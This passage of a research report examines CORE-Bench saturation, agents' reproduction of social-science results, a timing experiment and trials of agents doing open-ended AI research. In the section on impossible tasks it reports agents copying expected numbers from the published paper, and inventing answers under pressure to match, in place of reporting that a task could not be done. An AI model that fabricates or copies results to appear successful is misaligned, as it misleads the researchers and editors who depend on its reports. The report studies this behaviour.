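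Akhtar and colleagues also offer a graded index from 0 to 1, equal to exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by the standard error. Nadgir and colleagues report only the yes-or-no result, but the index calculated from their figures is about 0.85 for v1.1 ("high") and 0.60 for OOD ("moderate"). Akhtar and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 to count 29 of their 60 benchmarks as saturated, and OOD falls below that cut-off.

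The choice of agents also matters. Four of the five agents tied at 97.4% on v1.1 are GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI with different settings, so they would probably score alike on almost any test. If only each model's best score counted, Opus 4.5 would be fifth with 89.7%, 10.3 points below the top score. That gap is well within the lenient margin, which would then be 23.8 points, but just outside the stricter one of 9.5. The formula is unreliable this close to 100%, so this is only a hint that v1.1 can still separate the best models from slightly older ones.

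The v1.1 results support calling CORE-Bench solved, at least for papers whose code is known to run. The scores are close to the maximum, and the audit removed many of the reasons to doubt them. A statistical tie between agents would not be enough by itself, because top scores can also bunch together well below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call "stagnation". They accept saturation as a sign that a task is solved only if the benchmark is valid.

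The v1.1 scores cover models up to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and there seem to be no published scores for later models. The top score has little room left to rise anyway. Anthropic points out that a test at 100% can no longer measure improvement but can still detect when an agent gets worse. v1.1 has already detected one such decline, when GPT-5.1's score dropped after an update to Codex CLI.

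## What does a near-perfect score say about agents' use in research?

A near-perfect score on CORE-Bench Hard means that an agent can get selected results from code already known to run. A journal editor checking a submission has a harder job, because the editor doesn't know in advance whether the code runs and wants to know whether the numbers in the paper are right.

### What the tasks leave out

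CORE-Bench contains no papers that fail to reproduce and no code that takes longer than 45 minutes to run. The questions cover only a few chosen results from each paper, and the agent never has to compare its results with the published ones.

The reasons were mostly practical. Siegel and colleagues had to run every capsule themselves, so they needed code that finished quickly on their own hardware. Marking a few results per paper is also easier than marking all of them. The test was not meant to cover irreproducible papers or comparisons with the published text.

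Kapoor acknowledged in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the time limit and the choice of single results may make the benchmark easier than real reproduction. An agent can run a ten-minute script, fix an error and try again several times in an afternoon, but a crash near the end of a three-day script can lose days of computation.

Reproducing a whole paper is harder than reproducing a single result, because one mistake is enough to fail. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test with 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, but it got every task right for only 78.0% of the papers. These papers have about four tasks each, and a paper can have far more results than that. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, counted an average of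 107 regression coefficients per paper in the tables of 48 economics and political science papers.

Another benchmark, *REPRO-Bench* (2025), does include the comparison with the published text. For each of 112 social science studies, the agent gets the full paper and the authors' files and has to judge whether the two agree. The best agent was right 36.6% of the time, but that result is from 2025 and is weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

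### Can an agent tell when a result does not reproduce?

SocSci-Repro-Bench includes ten tasks that are impossible because data or code is missing, and the correct response is to report this. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex each attempted the ten tasks three times and did so every time.

The researchers then repeated the test, this time also giving the agents the published paper. Claude Code's score on the impossible tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex CLI's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A copied number always agrees with the paper, so it can't serve as an independent check.

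In a third version, the agents had the paper and a prompt that told them to explore defensible alternative analyses and pick the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code scored 70.0% on the impossible tasks and Codex CLI 60.0%. These scores are more fairly compared with those from the version in which the agents had the paper and an ordinary prompt. Against that version, the new prompt lowered only Codex CLI's score. Claude Code did better by two answers out of 30, so its drop from the original 100% seems to have come from access to the paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* attributes both low scores to the prompt, but it compares Claude Code's 70.0% with the original 100%.

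The same prompt helped Codex CLI on the benchmark as a whole. The share of tasks on which it produced no usable output fell from 17.8% to 0.5%, apparently because it stopped giving up. But the pressure to match the paper also made it more likely to invent an answer.

### A 93% pass rate and 32% confidence

An agent that makes mistakes is still useful if it can identify which of its answers to doubt. Nadgir and colleagues tested this on CORE-Bench v1.1 with five Codex CLI agents, using models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They ran each agent five more times and asked it after each task how confident it was. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%.

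The agents' low confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check by hand, because no agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing. Agents became less confident as more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right. For example, an agent that fixes six errors while installing packages can end up with a correct answer but little confidence in it.

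Someone who cannot check the answer can therefore rely only on the average pass rate. Suppose an editor has an agent check 100 papers, of which 20 do not reproduce, and the agent gets a wrong number 7% of the time. It will flag the 20 bad papers and about six of the 80 good ones, so roughly one flag in five is a false alarm. If only five of the 100 papers are bad, it will flag about 12, and more than half of those will be false alarms. The error rate in practice is probably higher than 7%, because that figure comes from papers chosen because their code runs.

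Repeating the run helps catch errors only if the agent makes different mistakes each time. Nadgir and colleagues found that more accurate agents were also more consistent, partly because an agent that nearly always passes has little room to vary. Running a second agent with a different scaffold is probably a better check. Opus 4.5 passed different tasks in CORE-Agent and OpenCode often enough that comparing the two sets of answers would have exposed many of the errors.

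### Does an agent save a researcher time?

In practice, a researcher can work alongside an agent and correct it. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment, published in June 2026, to measure how this affects working time. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one chosen result from each of 20 papers. Ten of the papers had won awards at machine learning conferences. The other ten were social science papers that the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published studies, had already examined. The team deliberately included two that the institute had rated less than perfectly reproducible.

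Each evaluator attempted ten papers, five with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and five without AI, for a total of 50 sessions. Evaluators were randomly assigned their papers and whether to use AI on each one. In the manual sessions, they could search the web and read sites such as Stack Overflow, but not use AI tools or AI search summaries. In the assisted sessions, the agent worked by itself but was told to stop and ask for help after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error. Each session was limited to three hours.

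Some papers take longer than others, and some people work faster. To allow for both, the team used a fixed-effects regression:

log(duration) = α + β · Manual + γₚ + δᵣ + ε

Manual is 1 for a session without AI and 0 for a session with the agent. The term γₚ adjusts for each paper, δᵣ adjusts for each evaluator, and ε is the remaining variation. The paper adjustment keeps a slow paper from making the method used on it look slower. At least one person tried each paper manually and at least one with the agent, so every paper contributes to the comparison. The logarithm turns the effect into a ratio.

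The estimate of β was 0.7485, which means manual sessions lasted e^0.7485 = 2.11 times as long as assisted ones (p = 0.002). The standard error of 0.092 accounts for the tendency of sessions by the same person to be alike. The estimate is imprecise because there were only five people. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 1.6 to 2.8.

The time limit probably makes the estimate too low. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit, and the model treats them as if they had ended there. None of the assisted sessions did. The clock also kept running while the agent worked and the evaluator waited. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything once the evaluator had started it, so the saving in human effort may have been larger than the saving in time.

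In the other six sessions, the evaluators had to help. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of a dataset until the evaluator told it to consult the paper. Another estimated that training 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days and stopped to ask what to do. The evaluator and the agent agreed to use models that the paper's authors had already trained. Evaluators found the agent useful for setting up the software in all 25 sessions and for running the code in 23.

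The experiment gives little reason to think the agent made the results more accurate. The reproduced value matched the published one, exactly or within a tolerance, in 18 of 25 assisted sessions and 15 of 25 manual ones. But five of the manual sessions failed because they ran out of time. Among sessions that finished, the match rate was 72% with the agent and 75% without it.

A match also does not prove that a session went well. The team's only answer key was the papers themselves. If a paper's code gives a different number from the printed one, a careful agent should not get a match. The agents could also read the paper, and such access led agents to copy numbers in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Their instructions did forbid changes to the code's scientific logic, and the team published the session logs.

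At least one session matched the published value for 18 of the 20 papers, including both papers the institute had rated as imperfect, so matching a single number shows little about a whole paper.

The evaluators were co-authors of the study and knew when they had the agent's help, so their expectations may have affected how they worked. All five have a master's degree in data science. The papers were fairly favourable cases, since they had public code and data and their code was expected to run in under 45 minutes. Award-winning papers may also have better code than most. The sample was too small to show whether the agent helps more in some fields than in others. The experiment also did not measure what researchers learn about an analysis by working through its code by hand.

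### Messier code, or no code at all

CodeOcean requires authors to provide a working software environment, so the code in its capsules tends to be tidy. SocSci-Repro-Bench takes its papers from five repositories, and many of their packages have missing dependencies or file paths that exist only on the author's computer. Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 97.4% of the tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1, but it got every task right for only 35.8% of the papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Claude Code got past all of these technical problems, and most of its failures were wrong answers.

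Messy code may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers also restricted web search, removed titles and authors' names from the files, and used their own prompts. Even so, an agent's score on v1.1 seems to be a poor guide to how it will do on other people's files.

The same researchers also tested both agents on the 28 social science papers in the original CORE-Bench, and both answered every question correctly. After they removed the identifying details, Claude Code fully reproduced 81.0% of the papers and Codex CLI 69.0%. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* presents this drop as evidence that the agents had been retrieving some answers instead of computing them.

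That may be right, but about two-thirds of Codex CLI's loss came from papers whose code it could not get to work. A title or an author's name might help an agent with that too, for example by helping it recall which software a project used. There was little sign of memorised answers on SocSci-Repro-Bench itself. Claude Code scored 96.2% on tasks from papers published after its training data ended and 93.3% on tasks from earlier papers.

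Kohler and colleagues went further and withheld the authors' code. They used 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. A language model described each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in copies of its results tables. The agents received the description, the blanked tables and the original data, and had to write the analysis from scratch. They did not get the paper itself, because agents in early trials had often copied the results from it.

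For the three best agents, between 85% and 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the originals. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, produced coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original value more than 80% of the time. This threshold is generous because a standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between samples, and both analyses used the same data. A faithful reconstruction should therefore give almost exactly the same number.

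Most of the errors arose because the papers did not fully describe their methods, and the agents caused a smaller share. Because the agents write their own analysis, this kind of test can also reveal mistakes in the authors' code, which CORE-Bench cannot do.

### CORE-Bench as evidence that AI can automate AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that AI is already speeding up its own development and could one day design its own successor. Part of its evidence is that CORE-Bench scores went from roughly 20% to saturation in fifteen months. The article calls the ability to reproduce research "a prerequisite" for agents to conduct original research.

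Those claims are fair, and the first matches the CORE-Bench team's own argument from 2024. But the article overstates what the test involves. An agent reports a few specified values and never checks them against the paper, while the article says a model has to "rerun everything and confirm it can replicate the paper's results".

Reproducing results is weak evidence that agents can do the rest of research, but the article also offers more direct evidence. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent about a week on it. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic concedes that Claude still has large gaps in judgement about choosing goals, but argues that most progress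 in AI is incremental and that Claude is already good at incremental work.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research and development will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He based this on his reading of public information about AI progress. CORE-Bench can support only a small part of such a forecast, because a research system would also have to decide what to study and when to abandon an idea.

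Members of the CORE-Bench team have since tested those abilities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

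The agents handled the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the human reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and then, with 110 hours left, argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar problems.

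These results fit the view that CORE-Bench measures engineering skill and little else that research requires. But two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions using their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and stronger models have appeared since.

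They also accept that progress in AI may not depend on open-ended research of this kind, which is close to Anthropic's argument. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far agents can advance AI by working on problems with a measurable goal. Narayanan doubts that AI can keep improving itself "simply by hill climbing at scale", meaning by making many small gains on a fixed measure. But MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Narayanan is also "very open" to the possibility that the limits on judgement and creativity will shift quickly.

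The team was more dismissive in its 2024 launch post on AI as Normal Technology, where it wrote that visions of AI automating science "aren't within reach". That was before AI's results in mathematics in 2026. In November, for example, the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Clark, in *Self-sustaining space economies; AI for science progress*, called the result "an evocative taste of the singularity". AI can clearly produce new science in at least some fields. Mathematics suits it because a conjecture states exactly what needs proving and a computer can check the proof. The agents that tried to write NeurIPS papers, by contrast, had to work out what would count as a good answer.
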